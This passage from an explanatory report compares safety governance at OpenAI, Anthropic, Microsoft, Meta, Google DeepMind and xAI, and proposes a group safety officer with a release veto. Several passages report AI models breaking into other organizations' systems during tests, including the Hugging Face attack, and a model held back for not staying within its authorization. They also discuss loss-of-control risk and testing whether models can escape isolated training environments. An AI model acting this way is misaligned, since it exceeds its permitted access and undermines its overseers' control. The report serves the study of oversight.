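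The case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

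### A year after the agreement

By early December 2026, OpenAI had met one of the commitments that critics were watching most closely, and the rest were late or unsettled.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, due late October | Appointed September 9 |
| First annual public report on the mission, due around the same time | No public sign of it |
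| Revised Preparedness Framework, announced in August | No public sign of it |
| Stock market listing | Not in 2026, possibly in 2027 |

The new director is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The appointment may change the committee more than that overlap suggests, because the committee now has a second member with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the PBC's board.

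In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior they could verify. Some commenters on his post doubted that the committee could halt a release if the company ignored it.

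The annual report would be an obvious place to answer them. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to disclose there when the committee had delayed releases, what staff the committee had, and how it had learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, but the report doesn't have to mention the committee.

OpenAI's delay in revising the Preparedness Framework had a more immediate effect. In the existing text, OpenAI promised an update before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, but the text doesn't specify safeguards for such a model. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It restarted the run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's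 *Path to Astra* classed the company's Astra model as critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level.

OpenAI released Astra within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to Сизов, so it presumably approved this one without a revised framework to judge it by. A power to act regardless of thresholds is useful in this situation, but it also leaves the members to rely heavily on their own judgment and on what OpenAI's staff tell them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. In February, OpenAI had disputed a similar accusation by a watchdog about an earlier model.

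A stock market listing could put more pressure on the arrangement. OpenAI had filed confidentially for one by June, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would be the wrong moment given the work needed on safety, according to ynet's *סם אלטמן*. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

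Even if they do, shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to shares and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. The coalition estimates that the Foundation's stake may already have fallen to about 22%, which would lower the figure to 86%, and at a stake of 15% it would be 78%. Each large sale of new shares would therefore make it somewhat easier for investors to remove a PBC director they considered too cautious. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, and investors would have no vote on who sits on its committee.

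## Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI: officers, boards and joint committees

OpenAI's safety committee gets much of its power from a contract with the company it oversees. The arrangements at Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI are based mostly on policies the companies can rewrite themselves. Meta has similar policies for AI, but a US regulator's order protects its privacy officers. It is often unclear which subsidiaries these rules cover.

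| Company | Who approves or oversees | Which companies the rules cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | The policy doesn't mention subsidiaries |
| Microsoft | Senior executives, and a joint board with OpenAI for some OpenAI models | Microsoft and OpenAI; unclear for Microsoft's subsidiaries |
| Meta | A leadership team for AI models, protected officers for privacy | The privacy order covers Instagram and WhatsApp; unclear for AI |
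| Google | Councils at Google DeepMind and Google | Unclear for Alphabet's other companies |
| xAI | "Risk owners" whom xAI has not named | Unclear since the mergers with X and SpaceX |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and handles reports of violations.

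The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. In the five-company example, the officer would probably review the licence that gives the joint venture a copy of the model. But the policy doesn't explicitly require the officer's consent to a contract or give the officer authority inside another company, so it is unclear how the policy applies to the joint venture with Blackstone and others that Anthropic announced in May 2026.

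Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. If both must approve, the officer has a veto. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also has no rule about who appoints or dismisses the officer, so the chief executive might be able to replace an officer who disagrees.

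Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role in 2024, according to AI Productivity. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, and a chief science officer already understands the models, but he is also partly judging his own work. A developer that combined the two jobs would also need someone else for the EU Code's monitoring role, which excludes anyone responsible for research.

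Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed in public. If a model in internal use significantly increases certain risks, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing this. The next Risk Report must also review how Anthropic decided to use such models internally and whether the decision still seems reasonable. The policy therefore covers internal use more clearly than OpenAI's agreement with California does, although the public may hear about a model weeks after staff have started using it.

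Some evidence suggests that people at Anthropic check compliance in detail. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. These lapses are small and don't show whether the officer has ever refused a release.

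### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trustees include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The Trust usually advises or receives information, but a few decisions need its approval.

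| Decision | Who must approve | Who is only consulted or informed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary Risk Report and the plans based on it | Chief executive and officer | Board and Trust, afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Board and Trust as well | – |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Trust | Board |
| Changes to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | Trust |

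The second row of the table covers the argument that competitors' models already create most of the risk. Anthropic can use this argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The word "major" weakens this requirement because the officer interprets the policy. The Trust's right to vote may therefore depend on the opinion of one of the two people whose decision it would be checking.

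Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Trust most of its power over outside review. The Trust can now request a review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.2 also made regular briefings mandatory, covering model training, test results and safeguards.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review that nobody has requested only if two conditions hold. The first is that the report covers a model that could, for example, replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside expert could not properly judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition holds, so the others can't block a review by disagreeing.

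The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, which is a stricter test than the White House accord's, which says only "independent". Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and Trust and have 30 days to comment, but by then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. A reviewer who found a serious mistake could embarrass Anthropic into changing course but could not delay the original decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the February 2026 rewrite, welcomes the added transparency but points out that the company still largely reports on itself.

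The Trust's greatest power is over the board. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. The Trust can elect and remove these directors but can't itself dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop an imminent release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to block it. They could replace directors who refused, but the release might happen before they did.

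Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who could refuse when safety and commercial interests conflict. Public shareholders can't do much either way, because a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

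This protects Anthropic from impatient investors. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The Trust's membership partly supports that view, although trustees can ask experts for help and can now order an outside review.

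On safety issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, while Anthropic's must balance shareholders' interests against the company's mission and the interests of people the company affects. An Anthropic director could therefore lawfully support a costly delay, or cite shareholders' interests in opposing it.

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The July policy doesn't mention this committee or require its approval for anything. The committee would be an obvious place to settle a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

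### Reports from staff, and a compliance post in Dublin

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like. They can choose between the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a summary every quarter, and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

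This lets an employee in Dublin or Tokyo bypass local managers, which would have helped the whistleblower at Danske Bank's Estonian branch. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the channel covers only breaches of the scaling policy, and that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published. AIWI also found that research partners and organizations that test models seem to be allowed to use the channel.

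A central reporting channel may not be enough in Europe. EU law generally requires a company with 50 or more workers to have its own channel, and the European Commission considers that a large subsidiary can't rely only on its parent's. An employee of an Irish company might therefore be able to choose between a local recipient who knows the company and a central one who has the power to act on problems with the model. The group officer would need to hear about safety reports made through either channel, without learning the names of people who wanted to stay anonymous.

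Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer*, an advertisement for a post in Dublin, describes a different job, in which the officer turns laws such as the EU's AI Act into controls, tests those controls and reviews documents for regulators. The officer reports to the Head of Integrity & Compliance and regularly presents risks to senior managers and the board. The advertisement describes some of this work as "second-line", which fits the IIA's model. It lists no power to approve or block releases and doesn't mention the directors of any Irish company.

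Anthropic keeps its legal duties and its voluntary policy in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy California's SB 53 and other regulations. Its scaling policy sets out what Anthropic considers best practice, even where this differs from the law. The separation lets Anthropic go further than the law requires without making every voluntary goal a legal duty.

It could also leave some problems outside both officers' roles. Suppose the filter on a new model fails in Polish. The compliance officer might ask whether the law requires Polish tests, and the Responsible Scaling Officer whether the failure could contribute to a catastrophe. If both answers are no, a serious but less than catastrophic problem could belong to neither of them. Anthropic's other safety teams might pick it up, but a group officer's mandate should cover such problems explicitly.

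### Microsoft's test in India

In a 2023 statement of its AI safety policies, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. This check was unusual because neither company is the other's subsidiary. The two had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed under them.

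By then Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on members of the public in India without the board's prior approval. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot in Bing. Microsoft launched the new Bing publicly in February 2023 and confirmed in March that it ran on GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the Indian test to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (June 2024). Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval for the test. He said that the board, after learning of it, did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that some Bing users had received results from an early version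 of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand. It said the tests received approval later.

Microsoft conceded the central fact, so it doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's second-hand account. There is less evidence about why it happened. Microsoft described the tests as small, and its staff may have thought that a limited trial didn't count as a release. A broad definition of release would have closed that loophole, and a chatbot can insult or mislead people in a small trial too.

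Approval is also a much weaker check when it comes after the event. By the time the board considered the Indian test, Microsoft had a working product and users, so refusing would have meant telling a partner to withdraw the product. The board could not shut the model off itself, because Microsoft could run it on its own servers.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that an employee mentioned it to one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had raised it. Hagey also writes that Altman once told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

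A later dispute was about whether a model needed approval. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that idea. Each of these problems would have been easier to catch if the safety board itself had recorded every request, exemption and approval in a register that directors of both companies could read. An engineer could then have made the servers refuse any model that had no entry.

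Microsoft has since adopted rules for its own models in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which has the same title as OpenAI's later document. Microsoft tracks whether its models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or do AI research. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to medium or lower and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework gives no independent officer the power to block the executives' decision, and doesn't explain how it would apply to a separate subsidiary.

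The status of the joint Deployment Safety Board is now uncertain. When Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership in October 2025, they described an expert panel that would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, but they did not mention the board.

### Meta's privacy officers

Meta has the best-protected compliance officers of the five companies, though they work on privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of violating an earlier order on users' data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and lasts 20 years.

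The order required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board. According to *FTC Imposes $5 Billion Penalty and Sweeping New Privacy Restrictions on Facebook* (2019), an independent nominating committee would choose its members, and only a supermajority of the board could remove them. The privacy committee approves the appointment of the compliance officers who run the privacy program, and only the committee can remove those officers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, can't remove them even though he controls most of the shareholders' votes.

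The order's privacy program also covers Instagram and WhatsApp, and Facebook must review every new or changed product, service or practice before introducing it. Every quarter, the compliance officers and Zuckerberg must each separately certify that the program complies with the order. Each can face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate, so an officer has a personal reason not to sign just because the chief executive has.

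In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, misleading parents about who could contact their children through the Messenger Kids app, and giving some app developers more access to private data than it had admitted. An independent assessor required by the order had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program, which the FTC thought serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. Meta called the action a political stunt and challenged the FTC's power to reopen the order.

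Some of the conduct in the FTC's complaint happened before the 2020 order took effect, so the officers can't be responsible for all of it. The assessor's findings, however, concerned the program they were supposed to run. Security of tenure may have made the officers more willing to object, but it wasn't enough to make the program work.

In 2023, the FTC proposed a much stronger remedy that would bar Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order. That would give an outsider something close to a veto, which even the 2020 order had not given the compliance officers.

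A lawsuit has raised doubts about how well the program was applied at WhatsApp, a Meta subsidiary. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security there, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and that he had warned senior executives that this might violate the 2020 order. Meta rejected his account and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If he is right, a group officer could have found the problem by testing who had access.

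A duty to review every product also creates a lot of work. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would usually get an instant decision after filling in a questionnaire. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still handle new and complicated issues. This could give reviewers more time for the cases that matter, as long as the questionnaire identifies those cases and product teams answer it honestly.

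Meta's most capable AI models fall under a separate *Frontier AI Framework*, which gives a leadership team the final say. The team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Its members don't have the compliance officers' protection from dismissal, and the framework doesn't specify how a release by a subsidiary would reach them.

### Google DeepMind's councils and Alphabet's committees

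Google's parent, Alphabet, created compliance bodies in 2025 because of a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its directors and executives of exposing the company to antitrust liability. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

The settlement provided for a board committee devoted to risk and compliance, which the audit committee had previously handled. A committee of senior vice presidents below it would deal with regulatory issues and report to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Another committee would bring together product managers and compliance specialists. This arrangement connects the people who build products with the board, and Alphabet has to keep it for at least four years. Information about AI safety could also pass through these committees, but the settlement didn't give any of them a veto over models.

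Decisions on models go through other bodies. Google DeepMind, the group's main AI laboratory, has a *Frontier Safety Framework* that defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. Once a model reaches such a level, its developers must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards are adequate. General release requires an "appropriate" governance body to accept that argument first. The third version, from September 2025, extended such reviews to some large internal uses.

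The February 2025 version of the framework named three bodies that might approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The framework linked them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell whether a disputed model needs one approval or three. If one council refused and another agreed, the public rules would not determine which decision prevails.

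Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines, is a separate Alphabet company, and Demis Hassabis runs both it and Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind gave Isomorphic a model, the model would pass from one company to another without reaching the public. The framework doesn't specify whether this counts as a release, an internal use or neither.

In *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Parmy Olson of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure. They didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. It kept the power to coordinate safety across the group, and DeepMind lost a chance to gain the power to refuse Google's orders.

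### How xAI's mergers moved responsibility

Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, combined with his social media platform X in March 2025. The rocket company SpaceX acquired the combined business in February 2026. Within a year, the people responsible for the Grok chatbot's safety went from working at a company that did little except AI to working in one part of a company that also launches satellites.

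The xAI *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns particular risks to "risk owners" and lists shutting down a system as a possible response to an imminent threat. It doesn't create a board committee with power over releases. It also predates SpaceX's purchase of xAI, so it doesn't identify who at SpaceX would settle a dispute between a risk owner and the managers of Grok.

In January 2026, before that purchase, people used Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, children, and posted them on X. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X because they were applying laws that cover online platforms. California's Attorney General investigated xAI, which had built the model. X and xAI already had the same parent, but each law still applied to a particular company, which is the regulatory partitioning that Pargendler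 describes.

After the outcry, X and xAI restricted image generation to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Common control helped because one person could order changes to both the model and the platform, but it had not led anyone to stop the feature before the harm. An officer responsible for both companies might have asked what would happen when a permissive image model could publish directly to a huge social network. Neither company could judge that risk by looking only at its own product.

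The merger with X also likely changed xAI's status under SB 53, which classes a frontier developer as large if its group's revenue exceeds $500 million a year. By outside estimates, X earned more than $2 billion a year from advertising, so the merger could have put xAI over that threshold without any change to its models or safety staff.

The staff appears to have changed. In February 2026 *The Verge* quoted a former employee who called safety a dead organization at xAI. One anonymous source is weak evidence about a whole company, but xAI has published little that outsiders could use to check the claim.

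### Scores for written policies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these policies. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The criteria cover identifying, analyzing and reducing risks, and governing that process. The governance criteria include whether a board committee oversees risk decisions and whether the company has people whose job is to challenge management.

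Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. On many points, no company had written down what the researchers were looking for.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU's Code, but leaves out Microsoft. It looks at whether each company bases its decisions to proceed on an acceptable level of risk and assigns responsibility at every level of the organization. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which an expert panel grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents.

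| Company | SaferAI score for the framework, July 2025 | AI Safety Index grade, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

Meta's document was slightly better than Google DeepMind's, but Google DeepMind got the better grade once the experts considered what the companies did. Each column combines many subjects, so neither measures group oversight by itself. A company with a strong board committee could have a low total because it had written little about biological weapons.

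The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI added its governance framework in May. Even an up-to-date framework score can omit a company's most important safeguard. OpenAI's approval right comes from an agreement with California and an unpublished contract, which are both outside its Preparedness Framework. Conversely, Microsoft would have earned credit in 2022 for a framework promising that a joint board would review every release, even though its engineers were testing GPT-4 in India without asking the board.

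## A worked design for a group of AI companies

The hypothetical group could borrow from each of these companies. Before it can write a procedure, it has to decide who may stop a release. That power could go to a board committee, an outside body, an officer in management, or safety staff inside the engineering teams.

### Who should hold the power

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want US states to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. Its audit duties would resemble those of a listed company's audit committee. A new chief executive could not abolish the committee, whereas BP's chief executive could downgrade the safety function. Fan and Nguyen also argue that voluntary structures have not worked well, citing the resignations of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team in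 May 2024 despite the company's nonprofit parent.

Fan and Nguyen's committee would recommend a compliance framework and require audits, but the proposal doesn't give it the power to stop a release. Part-time directors would also struggle to read every file, and a US state's corporate law would not cover the Irish company. Fan and Nguyen accept that startups would find the committee costly.

An outside body is harder for the company to punish. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend one with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, published reasons and some binding decisions. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which decides whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or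 in part.

They concede that moderating posts differs from governing AI. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Speed is another difficulty. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, says the Oversight Board's rules require eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person and normally two days for a remote one. It adds that an outside body takes longer to get information, and that a company which ignores a binding decision faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. If the body only advises, the company can act without consulting it. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them.

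In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people there for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The evaluators should learn a good deal and can publish it, but that doesn't give them the power to stop a launch.

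An officer in management can phone the engineer who ran a test and get an answer that afternoon. Insiders can also hold back valuable products. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But the officer's power may last only as long as the chief executive supports it. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) makes a similar objection to relying on the discretion of a few executives, even when they withhold a dangerous model.

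Safety staff who work inside the engineering teams can fix a problem before anyone has announced a launch date. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who also runs research. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

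Under the embedded approach, each team may see only its own part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks and divided the work by subject, leaving no team with the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each subject all reported to Jain. Engineers also have little protection if they object. Devin Kim, formerly of xAI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him before he could present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Elon Musk described an extreme form of the embedded approach when he said that at xAI "everyone's job is safety", a remark that thezvi criticizes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. If safety is everyone's job, it may be unclear who was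 responsible for testing a filter that fails in Polish.

The group can use all four, provided only one has a veto. Safety staff in the engineering teams would look for problems from the start. The group safety officer would advise and hold the veto. A committee of three non-executive directors of the parent would appoint the officer, hear appeals and decide on overrides. Outside evaluators would run their own tests and publish the results. The officer gets the veto because the committee meets too rarely, the evaluators know too little about the business and the engineers have too much to lose.

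The officer should also hire safety staff from older industries. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in October 2026, said that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. thezvi quotes his account in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that determined people can game any set of rules.

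### Which decisions need which power

The officer's power over a decision should depend on whether the group can undo it and whether it could harm people outside the company that makes it. If a decision is hard to undo and could hurt outsiders directly, the officer should have a veto. If only one of these is true, consultation is usually enough. If neither is, managers need only inform the officer.

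| Decision | Officer's power | Can the group undo it? | Whom it could harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New training run | Consulted; veto over how the run is isolated | Yes, by stopping it | Outsiders, if the model escapes |
| Internal use of a stronger model | Veto | Only partly | The group, and anyone the model can reach online |
| First release | Veto | Only partly | Anyone |
| Release by a second subsidiary | Informed if only the seller changes; otherwise veto | Mostly | Few people not already exposed |
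| Transfer of weights between companies | Veto | No | Anyone, if the copy leaks |
| Government contract | Consulted; veto over weights or weaker filters | With difficulty | Depends on the use |
| Acquisition | Consulted | With difficulty | Outsiders, mostly through later decisions |
| Change to safety policy | Consulted; the committee decides | Yes | People affected by later releases |

A full veto over training would put the officer in charge of much of the group's research. The US company can stop a run at any time, losing mostly money. But a model can do harm before anyone sells it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at other organizations in 2026 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all during tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without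 live internet access. The officer should therefore be able to block a run until testers have tried and failed to get out of the run's isolated environment.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. The group could extend the veto to the whole training run if the previous model had already exceeded one of its danger limits.

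The officer should be able to veto internal use because taking a model away from staff doesn't remove the code it has written or undo its help in building a successor. The officer could consent on condition that staff wait before using the model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Two weeks may be enough to run the standard tests, but probably not to discover a problem nobody thought to test for.

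Once the officer has approved a model, a second company can sell the same version with the same filter, in the same languages and to the same kinds of customer, after giving five working days' notice, because there is little new to judge. If any of those things changes, the second company needs the officer's consent. If the US company has withheld a model, a launch by the joint venture would be the first release, so the venture could not avoid the veto by calling itself the second seller.

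Model weights need the strictest controls because each additional copy must also be guarded. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Mathur reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The joint venture probably has weaknesses in its servers too, and fewer people to find them.

The officer should give advice on a government contract before anyone signs it, while it is still easy to change. Schuett and colleagues note that military partnerships aren't inherently bad but can increase risk. The parent's board decides whether to work for a defense ministry at all. The officer decides only whether the ministry may have the weights or a weaker filter.

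Schuett and colleagues also warn that mergers can shift a company's focus from safety to profit. The officer has no special skill in judging that risk or the price, so consulting the officer is enough. But an acquired company should get none of the group's models until it appears in the officer's register and the officer can see its logs. Danske Bank bought its Estonian business and never moved it onto the group's systems.

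A veto over safety policy would let the officer block any reduction in the officer's own power. The committee should instead decide on policy changes after reading the officer's advice. A looser rule should not apply to a model already under review.

### A release from notice to decision

Suppose the Irish company plans to release a new model on a Monday. The procedure would start four weeks earlier.

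| Step | Deadline | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 20 working days before release | The Irish chief executive registers the model, countries and languages |
| Evidence | 15 working days before release | He sends all test results and signs a statement that the model is safe |
| Advice | 10 working days after a complete file | The officer recommends release, changes or delay |
| Answer | 2 working days later | He accepts the advice or rejects it with reasons |
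| Consent or veto | 1 working day later | The officer decides; silence is not consent |
| Appeal | 2 working days after a veto | He can appeal to the committee, and the model stays blocked |
| Upholding or override | 5 working days after the appeal | The committee hears both sides and gives written reasons |
| Report to the boards | 24 hours after the final decision | All five boards get the decision and the reasons |

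The officer has one working day to return an incomplete file, and the ten days start again when the missing results arrive. If everything goes to plan, consent comes on the Thursday before the planned launch. A dispute that uses all the time allowed ends on the Monday after the planned launch, so an appeal delays the launch by at most a week.

Four weeks is a long time for an AI developer, and managers will say so. Chen told OpenAI's staff that release cycles had "come down greatly" and that this made safety harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Fixed deadlines make coordination easier because nobody has to negotiate a timetable for each launch. The safety staff in the engineering teams can also send test results as they come in, so the officer won't usually need the full ten days.

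In the Irish case, the filter fails the Polish test, and the officer advises the company to repair it until no more than one forbidden request in 100 gets through. The chief executive refuses, the officer vetoes the release, and the committee upholds the veto on appeal.

The company then needs a bigger test to get the veto lifted. The Polish test used only 50 requests, and a filter that lets through two in 100 has a 36% chance of stopping all 50 (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 300 requests, a filter that lets through one in 100 has only about a 5% chance of a perfect result. So the officer could require 300 varied requests in each language without a failure, and should lift the veto within two working days of seeing that result. This condition is strict, since a filter that was just good enough would usually fail it. The company can improve its chance of passing by running a larger test that allows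 a few failures.

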